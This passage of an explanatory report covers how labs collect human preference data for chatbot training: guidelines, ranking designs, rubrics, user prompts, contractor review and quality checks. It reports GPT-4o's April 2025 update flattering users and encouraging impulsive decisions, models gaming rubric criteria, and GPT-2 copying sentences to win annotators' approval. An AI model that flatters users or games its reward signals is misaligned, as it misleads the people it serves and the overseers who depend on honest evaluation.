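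The second problem can be serious. Suppose a lab tells annotators to prefer cautious answers to a certain kind of question, then reverses the rule after collecting three-quarters of the comparisons. Even if everyone follows the instructions, the cautious answer wins 75% of the time in the full dataset. A reward model trained on all of it minimizes its loss by predicting that 75%, which means scoring the cautious answer ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 higher than the direct one, even though the final guidelines favor the direct one. The lab can discard or relabel the old comparisons only if it knows which ones they are.

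A competitor who obtained both the dataset and the final guidelines, but not the history of changes, would probably blame careless annotators.

### Surge AI's exposed documents

In July 2025, Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) gave outsiders a look at a much longer set of rules. Surge had left an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" on Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. Many of its instructions are rulings on pairs of similar requests:

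| Subject | The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?", in general terms |
| Guns | Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how types of gun compare |
| Gay people | An essay claiming that they all push an agenda | A joke that isn't insulting |

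The burglary rule depends on two words, and a novelist might well ask the forbidden version out of curiosity. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher who studies digital labor, told Inc. that annotators have to work out whether a user is curious or dangerous, in what he called a "murky, gray zone". Futurism adds that a rule against encouraging anything illegal is vague because laws differ between countries.

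Surge told annotators that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before. It said that annotators who marked an answer as unsafe when they personally thought it was fine might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". So even with 83 pages of guidance, Surge wanted annotators to check their reading of the rules against their own intuition. Other instructions left less room for judgment. Chatbots could never give medical advice and had to refer the user to a professional, and annotators had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety.

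A competitor could have learned a good deal from this document, mainly which cases are difficult and how Surge decided them. It would have learned less about how to build a particular chatbot. Inc. did not connect the rules to any particular Surge customer, and Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It was last updated on 16 July 2024, only about a year before Inc.'s report, although Surge could have written most of it earlier.

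Business Insider's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* describes a second Surge document, this one about a named customer. The spreadsheet listed websites that annotators could use when working on Anthropic's models, including Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine, and sites they had to avoid, including Reddit and The New York Times. Anthropic said that Surge had made the list without Anthropic's knowledge or involvement. If so, some of the private know-how behind a model may be unknown even to the lab that trained it. The choice of approved sources could influence which facts annotators accept, and the lab would see only their judgments.

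### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has published far more about how it wants its models to behave than about how annotators should judge that behavior. In May 2024, it released the first Model Spec, which describes the behavior it wants. At the time, it intended researchers and annotators to use the Spec as guidelines when creating RLHF data, and parts of the text came from documents already used for that purpose.

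The Spec has since become a more general document. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was training models to follow the Spec's principles, but that the public text "may not include every detail". In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the Spec was mainly for people, and listed employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, but not annotators. Annotators may still work from internal guidelines based on the Spec, but the explanation does not cover how OpenAI turns a principle into instructions for a particular comparison.

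The Spec does address the problem that had led OpenAI to put helpfulness first in 2022. It assigns each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the highest rules, which mostly concern serious harm, but developers and users can change many of the others. For example, a user can override a guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. This lets OpenAI train a model to refuse some things everywhere and leave other limits adjustable, as Ouyang and colleagues had hoped to do.

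Some of the Spec's examples also closely resemble comparisons. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI shows one answer that starts on the plan and another that first demands an ethical justification. OpenAI labels the second a violation and explains why, whereas an ordinary entry in a preference dataset includes no reason. The Spec has relatively few such examples because OpenAI picks the ones that best illustrate a difficult boundary and leaves wider coverage to its evaluations. OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain, so anyone can copy the examples.

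OpenAI released a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it argues that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It reorganized the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version keeps firm safety boundaries and updates its account of which instructions take priority.

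*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the update also removed most of the detailed rules on style. OpenAI had already found that some of its advice was becoming unnecessary. For example, it once told models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. Even if models don't need a style rule, annotators may still need one to choose between a chatty answer and a terse one. Mercor recommends the Model Spec to its customers as a "best-in-class style guide", but they would now have to look in an older version for most of the style guidance.

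## Choosing the rating task

Once annotators have guidelines, a lab has to decide how many answers to show them at a time and what to ask about each. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank up to nine answers to the same prompt, whereas Meta showed its annotators two. In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to the interface affect what people do.

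### Ranking many answers

Ranking produces comparisons quickly because each answer is paired with every other. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. OpenAI's 33,207 training prompts would yield about 199,000 pairs if annotators always ranked four answers, and about 1.2 million if they always ranked nine. Both figures include ties, which OpenAI dropped. Ouyang and colleagues report an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts, so the actual number was probably nearer 199,000.

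An annotator who ranks nine answers reads nine texts and produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Collecting those pairs one at a time would mean reading 72 texts. But the 36 comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, and log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5, so a full ranking carries at most as much information as 18 or 19 separate choices between two answers. That is still about four times as much information per answer read as a single pair gives, provided annotators can tell the fifth-best answer from the sixth.

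Because the pairs overlapped, the reward model overfit in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled them all into one dataset. It fitted the training comparisons too closely and predicted new ones worse. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scattered those pairs across the dataset, so the model could train on the same answer eight separate times.

OpenAI cured this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together, so that they contributed to the same update. The loss for one prompt is the average over its pairs:

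loss = −(1/C) · Σ log σ(r_w − r_l), where C = K(K − 1)/2

Here r_w is the score of the preferred answer in a pair, r_l is the score of the other, and the sum runs over every pair. Dividing by C gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four.

Suppose four answers start with equal scores. They form six pairs, and each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down by 0.5/6. The best answer wins all three of its pairs, for a total push of 3 × 0.5/6 = 0.25. The second-best gets 0.08, the third −0.08 and the worst −0.25, so a single update starts to put all four in order. The reward model also processes each answer only once.

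Keeping each prompt's pairs together in training, instead of shuffling them, greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. OpenAI put 64 prompts in each batch, or up to 2,304 pairs, and still made only one pass through the data, because further passes quickly led to overfitting. A team that copied the ranking task but shuffled the pairs might well have blamed its annotators for the poor results, even though the main text of OpenAI's paper explains the problem.

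### Two answers and a strength scale

Touvron and colleagues at Meta chose to show two answers mainly because they wanted more varied prompts. An annotator with time to read 36 answers can cover 4 prompts by ranking nine answers to each, or 18 prompts by comparing two answers to each. Variety probably mattered more to Meta, which paid annotators to write prompts, than to OpenAI, which had a large supply of prompts from customers. To make the two answers differ, Meta took them from two versions of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

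Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, each a separate human choice. It left other designs for future work, and OpenAI didn't report a test of pairs against rankings either, so nobody outside the labs can say which method gives the better reward model for the same money.

A choice between two answers carries little information, so Meta also asked how much better the chosen one was. Annotators could pick "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used these ratings to add a margin, m, to the loss:

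loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The reward model now has to score the chosen answer higher by more than m before the loss becomes small. Take the two answers about boiled eggs, which a half-trained reward model scored at 1.8 and 0.6. With the larger of the two sets of margins that Meta tried, an annotator who chose the first answer would have had the following effect:

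| Annotator's rating | Margin | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 1.95 | 0.86 |
| Better | 2 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The margin makes a strong preference move the scores almost four times as much as a weak one. Without it, every row would be the same as the last.

The benefit was small. Average accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test rose from 62.5% to 62.9% with these margins and to 63.0% with smaller ones, and the gains came mostly from pairs with a clear winner. The margin also pushed scores toward the extremes, which worried Meta because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how scores are spread. With a margin, the difference between two scores also no longer translates directly into the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other.

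For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin after finding that it helped less as the dataset grew. It kept a four-level scale but used it as a filter, training only on pairs that annotators rated "significantly better" or "better". Asking annotators how strongly they preferred a response was therefore still worthwhile without the margin. A rival who copied the full Llama 2 recipe would have lost little by including the margin.

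### Ties and extra questions

Meta's annotators had to choose an answer even if they were unsure, while OpenAI encouraged ties. Lambert notes that Anthropic used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Because the scale has an even number of points, it has no midpoint for rating the answers as equal. Anthropic then reduced each rating to a choice of one answer over the other for training.

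Forcing annotators to choose between two answers can still capture indifference. Indifferent annotators will pick each answer about half the time, and the reward model will minimize its loss by scoring the two equally. OpenAI lost that information when it dropped ties. But if indifferent annotators share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, forced choices do harm because the reward model learns the habit too.

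OpenAI's annotators first saw each answer on its own page, where they scored its quality from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes/no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. They then saw all the answers together and sorted them into ranks. The published screenshot shows eight yes/no questions, so someone with nine answers to rank would have had to answer 72 such questions first.

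The reward model's loss used only the ranking. The annotators' answers to the other questions went into evaluation, where some showed that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text (21% against 41%). Most of the other faults annotators checked for were too rare to reveal a reliable difference between models. The questions may still have improved the rankings by making annotators read each response closely.

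Meta's safety annotators labeled whether each answer was safe, and Meta did use this label in training. A comparison alone doesn't show whether either answer is safe. If both answers explain how to build a bomb, the annotator still picks one, and the ordinary loss raises its score. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of Meta's safety comparisons. Meta added a term to the loss that taught the reward model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and the share of unsafe answers the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at predicting annotators' choices also rose slightly, from 63.7% to 64.5%.

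Meta also removed every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because its researchers believed people would prefer the safer answer.

### Judging conversations

People rarely ask a chatbot just one thing. Touvron and colleagues at Meta compared their dataset with seven public ones, and only the two from Anthropic contained conversations of more than one turn. Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns, and the company deliberately collected more long ones as the project went on.

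A lab can ask annotators to choose an answer after every message or only at the end of a conversation. Lambert describes asking only at the end as more common. When annotators choose after every message, the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer, and the lab splits it into one training example per turn. Meta did this for Llama 3.

Judging every turn yields more data from each conversation, but the examples overlap. A four-turn conversation becomes four examples, and its opening message appears in all of them. Lambert warns that splitting conversations carelessly can bias the training data. Annotators also rarely see how the model recovers from its worse answer, because the conversation continues from the better one, although real users will sometimes get the worse answer.

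Labs also differ on whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers. Meta's annotators judged answers to prompts they had written themselves. Customers wrote 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. OpenAI told annotators to work out what the customer wanted and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Annotators marked 7.9% of the training prompts as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that annotators might misread a customer's intention even when the prompt seemed clear.

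The person who writes a prompt knows what it means but may be too easy to please. Someone who asks for an opinion on their own poem may well choose the answer that praises it, which would teach the model to flatter. Lambert, inspired by John Schulman, an InstructGPT co-author, therefore asks whether somebody else should judge. This is hard to arrange in a live conversation because the writer needs the winning answer before sending the next message, so a lab that wants a choice at every turn will usually have to accept the writer's.

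### Editing the winner

An annotator comparing two answers can only pick the better one, and both may be poor. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators to improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers (edited > chosen > rejected).

When an annotator chooses between two answers and then corrects the chosen one, the task gives three preference pairs instead of one, because the edited answer is better than both originals. Suppose two answers to a question about train times both give the wrong platform, and the annotator picks the clearer one. That choice trains the reward model to score clear answers higher. If the annotator then corrects the platform, the edited and chosen answers differ only in that fact, so comparing them trains the model to score the correct platform higher.

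The ranking assumes that an edit improves the answer. If an annotator corrects the platform but introduces a mistake in the departure time, the edited answer still ranks first. Editing also takes longer than choosing and requires some of the writing skill that comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Critiques and rubrics

Labs can also ask annotators to write down their reasons. In askhoma's *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter says that for her first AI training task she read a user's conversation with a chatbot, graded it from 1 to 5 using a "bible" on how the assistant should respond, and typed a justification. Later she wrote scoring criteria in an online table and queued on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk through tasks with a reviewer. Longreads (2026) adds that between February and April four platforms hired her for seven projects and then dropped her from them, so she can't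 have had long to learn any one client's standards.

A written critique can explain almost anything, but Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that it is hard to turn into a number for training. A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, makes this easier. In its simplest form, each criterion has a weight, w, and the answer gets a score, s, on each:

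reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

K is now the number of criteria. For the tenant who wanted a note to her landlord about withholding rent, an expert might write the rubric below. Answer A is the firm note with the false legal claim, and answer B is the milder note with a warning for the tenant.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the landlord that she will withhold rent | 3 | Yes | No |
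| Makes no false legal claim | 4 | No | Yes |
| Warns her that withholding rent can lead to eviction in some places | 2 | No | Yes |
| Is firm and well written | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The expert decides in advance how to make a trade-off that OpenAI's guidelines left partly to annotators, and moving three points from the second criterion to the first would reverse the result. A language model can then check as many new answers against the criteria as training requires. But the rubric applies only to this prompt, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons can score an answer to any prompt.

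Rubrics have created a chain of new jobs. 凤凰网 describes people who write rubrics, people who grade those rubrics, and people who use the rubrics to write an ideal answer. Some also write out the reasoning behind each step, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. On the most elaborate projects, lawyers, bankers or consultants act as a team at an invented company and produce a hundred or more emails, meeting minutes and forecasts. Another team then uses these documents to devise tasks that the model fails, and writes rubrics for those tasks.

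Labs sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that the model fails, and these tasks are getting harder to find. In The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a linguistics expert recalls finding three or four a week when he worked with OpenAI's o3, but only one or two with GPT-5 in 2025. At the same weekly pay, each task would have cost at least 50% more.

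Expert-written rubrics serve both to teach models and to evaluate their answers, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). If the same experts write the rubrics for both purposes, a higher score may partly mean that the model has learned what those experts look for.

Published experiments suggest that rubrics work, though the gains are modest. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a trial on 402 prompts, with an average of about seven expert-curated yes/no criteria each. The average score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, which is welcome because OpenAI had attributed long-winded answers to its trainers' preferences. The true improvement is probably smaller, however, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts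 to pick the best version of the model.

Adding up points also loses information. A vague complaint about the cold that makes no legal claim would score 4 on the tenant's rubric, the same as answer A, although the two notes have nothing in common. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence of overall quality, using the kind of statistical model examiners use to score tests. A small Qwen model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks than one trained with a standard method.

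A model can also learn to satisfy the criteria without giving a better answer. It might add the eviction warning to every note about rent, even one that only asks for a receipt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this problem in medical questions and tries to reduce it with a different kind of rubric.

Researchers outside the big labs have few expert rubrics to work with, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. The models worked from reference answers, which stood in for an expert's knowledge. This is much cheaper than paying a doctor for several hours, but a model working from one good answer may not identify which mistakes a doctor would consider dangerous.

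## Taking prompts and feedback from real users

Comparisons, rankings and rubrics all start from a prompt, and a model trained on unrealistic prompts may do badly on real ones. A lab can get realistic prompts from the people who use its model. But few people send instructions to a model that can't follow them, so the first prompts have to come from somewhere else.

### How OpenAI collected its prompts

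GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so its customers wrote openings for it to continue. One of OpenAI's illustrative prompts is a numbered list of baby names, with Alfred and Theo filled in and the third line blank. To train a model that follows instructions, Ouyang and colleagues needed prompts that asked for such things directly, which customers rarely wrote for GPT-3.

They therefore had annotators write the first prompts, which were of three kinds:

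- any task the annotator could think of, provided the tasks varied enough;
- an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to judge the mood of a tweet, followed by tweets marked positive or negative;
- tasks based on what people had said they wanted to do when they applied for access to OpenAI's models.

The third kind gave OpenAI some idea of customers' needs before it had their prompts. To protect the applicants, a separate annotator read a list of applications and turned them into vague tasks, leaving out anything specific to one applicant.

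In the second kind, an instruction with K examples gave K training items, because each example could serve as the question while the other K − 1 provided context. The number of annotator-written prompts in OpenAI's demonstration data is therefore higher than the number of different tasks the annotators invented.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, and now had a reason to write instructions. OpenAI took most of its later prompts from there. It left out prompts from customers' finished products because consent was easier to get in the Playground, where an alert about training appeared each time someone switched to an InstructGPT model.

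OpenAI then prepared the prompts in four steps:

1. It removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with a long opening in common. A customer testing an advertising tool might send the same page of instructions a hundred times and change only the product.
2. It kept no more than about 200 prompts from each customer, so that a few heavy users could not dominate.
3. It assigned each customer's prompts entirely to training, validation or testing. Otherwise a model could have scored well on the test because it had trained on the same customer's other prompts.
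4. It filtered personal information out of the training prompts.

A competent engineer could copy these steps, although the paper doesn't specify how long a shared opening had to be. It also applies the cap per user in the main text but per organization in the appendix, so a company with ten users could have been limited to either 2,000 prompts or 200. The difference probably mattered little, because the average customer supplied only about five of the prompts used to train the reward model, which implies roughly 5,000 customers.

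The customers' share of the training prompts grew from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Written by annotators | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Annotators sorted the customer prompts used for comparisons by task. The largest categories were text generation (45.6%), open questions (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%) and rewriting (6.6%). Summarization, classification, extraction, questions about a supplied text and a miscellaneous category made up the rest. At least 96% of the whole dataset was in English. About a quarter of the reward model's training prompts included an explicit constraint, such as a length limit.

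This mix came from people experimenting with a developer's tool in 2021. A lab that copied the percentages for a different product, or for the same product a few years later, could easily have trained its model for the wrong users.

### The comparison with public task collections

OpenAI tested whether public data would have been enough. Ouyang and colleagues trained two more models of GPT-3's size, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are public collections of language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% (both ±4 points).

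The researchers' main explanation was the mix of tasks. Public collections favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also thought it was hard for public collections to match the variety of real requests.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. InstructGPT had also learned from comparisons through reinforcement learning, while the FLAN and T0 models had only imitated example answers. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, and the judges were OpenAI's annotators. The test was sensible for a company that wanted to please those customers, but it favored the model trained on their requests.

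A fairer comparison uses the model from InstructGPT's first step, which had also learned only by imitation. T0 won 26.8% of the time against this model, and FLAN won 29.8%. So OpenAI's data had a clear advantage even without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. But annotators had written 89% of its prompts, so the result is mostly evidence for the value of their prompts and answers, rather than of customers' prompts. A team with no customers could perhaps have gained much of the same advantage by paying people to write varied requests and good replies. It would have lacked the access applications, but a survey of potential users might have worked as well.

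To measure what customers' prompts added, OpenAI would have had to train one model on annotators' prompts and another on customers' prompts, with the same method and amount of data. It didn't report doing so.

### Prompts for teams without customers

Meta had annotators write the prompts for Llama 2-Chat's comparisons. A lab has more control over annotators than over customers, since it can ask them for more medical questions, longer conversations or, in later rounds, harder prompts. But annotators have to invent needs they may not have. Some may also have a chatbot write their prompts, and contractors have lost their jobs for using AI.

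Prompts written by annotators can look quite different from those of real users. In InstructGPT's demonstration data, the median prompt was 324 tokens long for annotators and 67 for customers (a token is a word or part of a word). Much of this gap presumably comes from the worked examples that OpenAI asked for, so it is weak evidence about Meta's prompts.

A team can also use conversations that others have collected. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected from a free website where visitors could talk to 25 models. They noted that commercial developers have far more such data but often withhold it for competitive reasons. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released a similar number in *WildChat*, collected from two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. Users of these chatbots had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a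 second window that their conversations could be published.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25, with about half the conversations on Vicuna-13B |
| Average user message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
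| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| Most common use | Help with writing, 62% | Coding and software |

Both services were free, needed no account, and ran at about the same time, but they attracted very different requests. The two teams classified prompts differently, and WildChat's figure comes from a sample of only 1,000 conversations, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Zhao and colleagues expected a surplus of coding questions because the site that hosted their chatbots is popular with programmers, yet coding made up only 6.7% of their sample.

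The lack of accounts may have attracted people who wanted privacy. At least one of two automatic filters marked 10.5% of WildChat users' messages as toxic, and most of what OpenAI's filter caught was sexual content. One prompt designed to make the chatbot write pornography appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some visitors may have come from countries where ChatGPT is banned, and notes that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's chatbot logs. It still considers WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind.

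Later versions of WildChat need even more care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses an expanded release in which the number of daily conversations sometimes jumps enormously. The researchers discarded everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of this traffic, which didn't look like conversation. They also removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks.

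OpenAI's published methods would help with some of these problems. Removing prompts with the same opening would eliminate most copies of the pornography prompt, and capping the number of prompts from each address would limit the heaviest users. Neither step would add prompts from people who never visited the site, such as those content to use ChatGPT with an account.

The logs also contain no preference data. Zheng and colleagues collected votes from some visitors who saw two answers side by side, but left the votes out of this release. They suggested that the prompts were valuable on their own because a team could generate new answers to them. That team would still have to pay annotators to compare the answers.

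Zhao and colleagues instead trained a small Llama 2 model to imitate the chatbots' replies. It scored 6.35 on a test graded by GPT-4, slightly above Meta's own chat model of the same size (6.26) and well below GPT-3.5 (7.94). In direct comparisons, it lost to Meta's model more often than it won. The experiment shows that raw logs can produce a respectable chatbot, but because the model learned from the replies as well as the prompts, it doesn't show how useful the prompts would be for collecting comparisons.

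These logs are huge by InstructGPT's standards. OpenAI trained its reward model on fewer than 27,000 customer prompts, and each public service had about 40 times as many visitors as that dataset had customers. A small team could therefore gather enough prompts if it could afford to run a free chatbot. Zhao and colleagues had to suspend their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money, and Zheng and colleagues needed dozens of high-end graphics processors.

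### Project Lily

Large developers no longer have to wonder what people will ask. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation published by the news site 404 Media in September, used leaked documents to describe how OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Each task has three stages:

1. The contractor reads a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation.
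2. The contractor summarizes what the user seems to want.
3. The contractor rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated.

One guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and sounds "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

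The second stage addresses a weakness of InstructGPT, whose annotators could misread a customer's prompt without anyone noticing. For example, if a user writes "my sister's wedding speech, make it shorter", one contractor might think the sister is giving the speech and another that the speech is about her, so they choose different answers. From the ratings alone, OpenAI would think they disagreed about quality, but the summaries would show that they had judged different requests.

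Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's "memories", which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include where they live. The summary makes some answers much easier to judge, since a good suggestion for a day out depends on the city, but it also makes the user easier to identify.

The contractors don't see ChatGPT usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details. OpenAI released a public version in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It covers eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

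On a standard benchmark, the public version found about 98% of the personal information. If the internal version also caught 98% of the personal details in ChatGPT conversations, and its mistakes were independent, a conversation with ten such details would have about an 18% chance of reaching a contractor with at least one visible (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). OpenAI warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, and that it is "not an anonymization tool".

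Even a perfect filter would leave in a lot of identifying information. A user might write that she is the only midwife on a small island and is about to leave her husband. Her message contains nothing from the eight categories, but anyone who knows the island would know who wrote it.

Masking can also make the data less useful. In OpenAI's example, the filter hides a product's launch date in an email. A contractor judging replies to that email could not check whether they gave the right date.

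Some users ask ChatGPT to keep what they write to itself, so they plainly don't expect a person to read it. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two users who allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy. OpenAI's early Playground customers at least saw an alert whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model.

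Anthropic confirmed to Cox that, like OpenAI, it uses human review to improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on AI personalization may access some of it.

A rival could learn the three-stage task from a news article and write comparable guides in a few weeks, but it could not get ChatGPT users' conversations that way. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and their requests keep OpenAI's prompts up to date, which a log from 2023 can't do. OpenAI has this advantage because its product is popular, so publishing every guide would not remove it.

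### Ratings from users

Users can also rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost almost nothing and come from the people the model is supposed to help. But unlike an annotator making a comparison, a user usually rates one answer without seeing an alternative. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was good, that it contained good news, or that the user was in a good mood. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may also be unable to tell that the reply is wrong.

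In a small experiment with user votes, Zheng and colleagues trained one model on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by visitors' votes, and another on 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first scored 5.86 on the GPT-4-graded test and the second 6.03. The researchers attributed the lower score to the quality of the open models' answers, since voters can only choose the best of the answers they are shown. The first model also had little more than half as much text to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about the value of voting.

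OpenAI had a more serious problem with ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

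OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how an April update led to sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

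A simplified example shows how this can happen. A user says they plan to quit a steady job and sell candles. The main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 higher than a gushing one, while two new signals each score the gushing answer 0.6 higher. If OpenAI adds only one of the new signals, the candid answer still wins by 0.4, but if it adds both, the gushing answer wins by 0.2 and training starts to push the model toward flattery. In reality, OpenAI named only one new reward signal, thumbs data, and the other changes may have worked differently.

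OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release. None of its pre-launch tests checked for sycophancy. Its trial with a small group of users went well, but it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers users preferred. If users reward flattery, such a trial will favor the flattering model for the same reason that training did.

The best warning came from "vibe checks," in which experienced OpenAI staff who know its Model Spec well talk to the model. Some of them said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the good measurements and released the model. It later called this "the wrong call" and said such concerns could block future releases even when the measurements looked good.

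This is one of the clearer public examples of tacit knowledge in this work. The testers noticed something but couldn't describe it precisely enough to win the argument. A competitor with the same ratings but without such testers would have had even less warning.

The evidence against thumbs data itself is weaker. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report the effect of removing only that signal. It also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its signals before or after the change, so other developers learned about the danger but not how much user feedback is safe to include.

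## Checking the quality of judgments

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes summaries that OpenAI's annotators liked and its researchers did not. They came from a version of GPT-2 that had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarizing news. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. The researchers blamed much of this on the quality of the data.

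### OpenAI's change of practice

The 2019 instructions for Reddit posts consisted of four short points, backed by about 100 examples. They penalized inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are nearly always accurate and easy to recognize at a glance, so an annotator in a hurry could use copying as a shortcut. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes this shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it".

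OpenAI was slow to notice poor judgments because annotators were judging a model that was still training. The vendor, Scale AI, typically had about 30 minutes to return a judgment. By the time it identified a poor annotator, that person's choices might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues began collecting judgments in large batches and training annotators first. New recruits were paid to complete a set of comparisons, and after some of them they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Annotators also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post and comparing the two summaries, which exposed ambiguities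 they might otherwise have missed.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Freelancers managed by Scale AI | Recruits from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge, paid by the hour |
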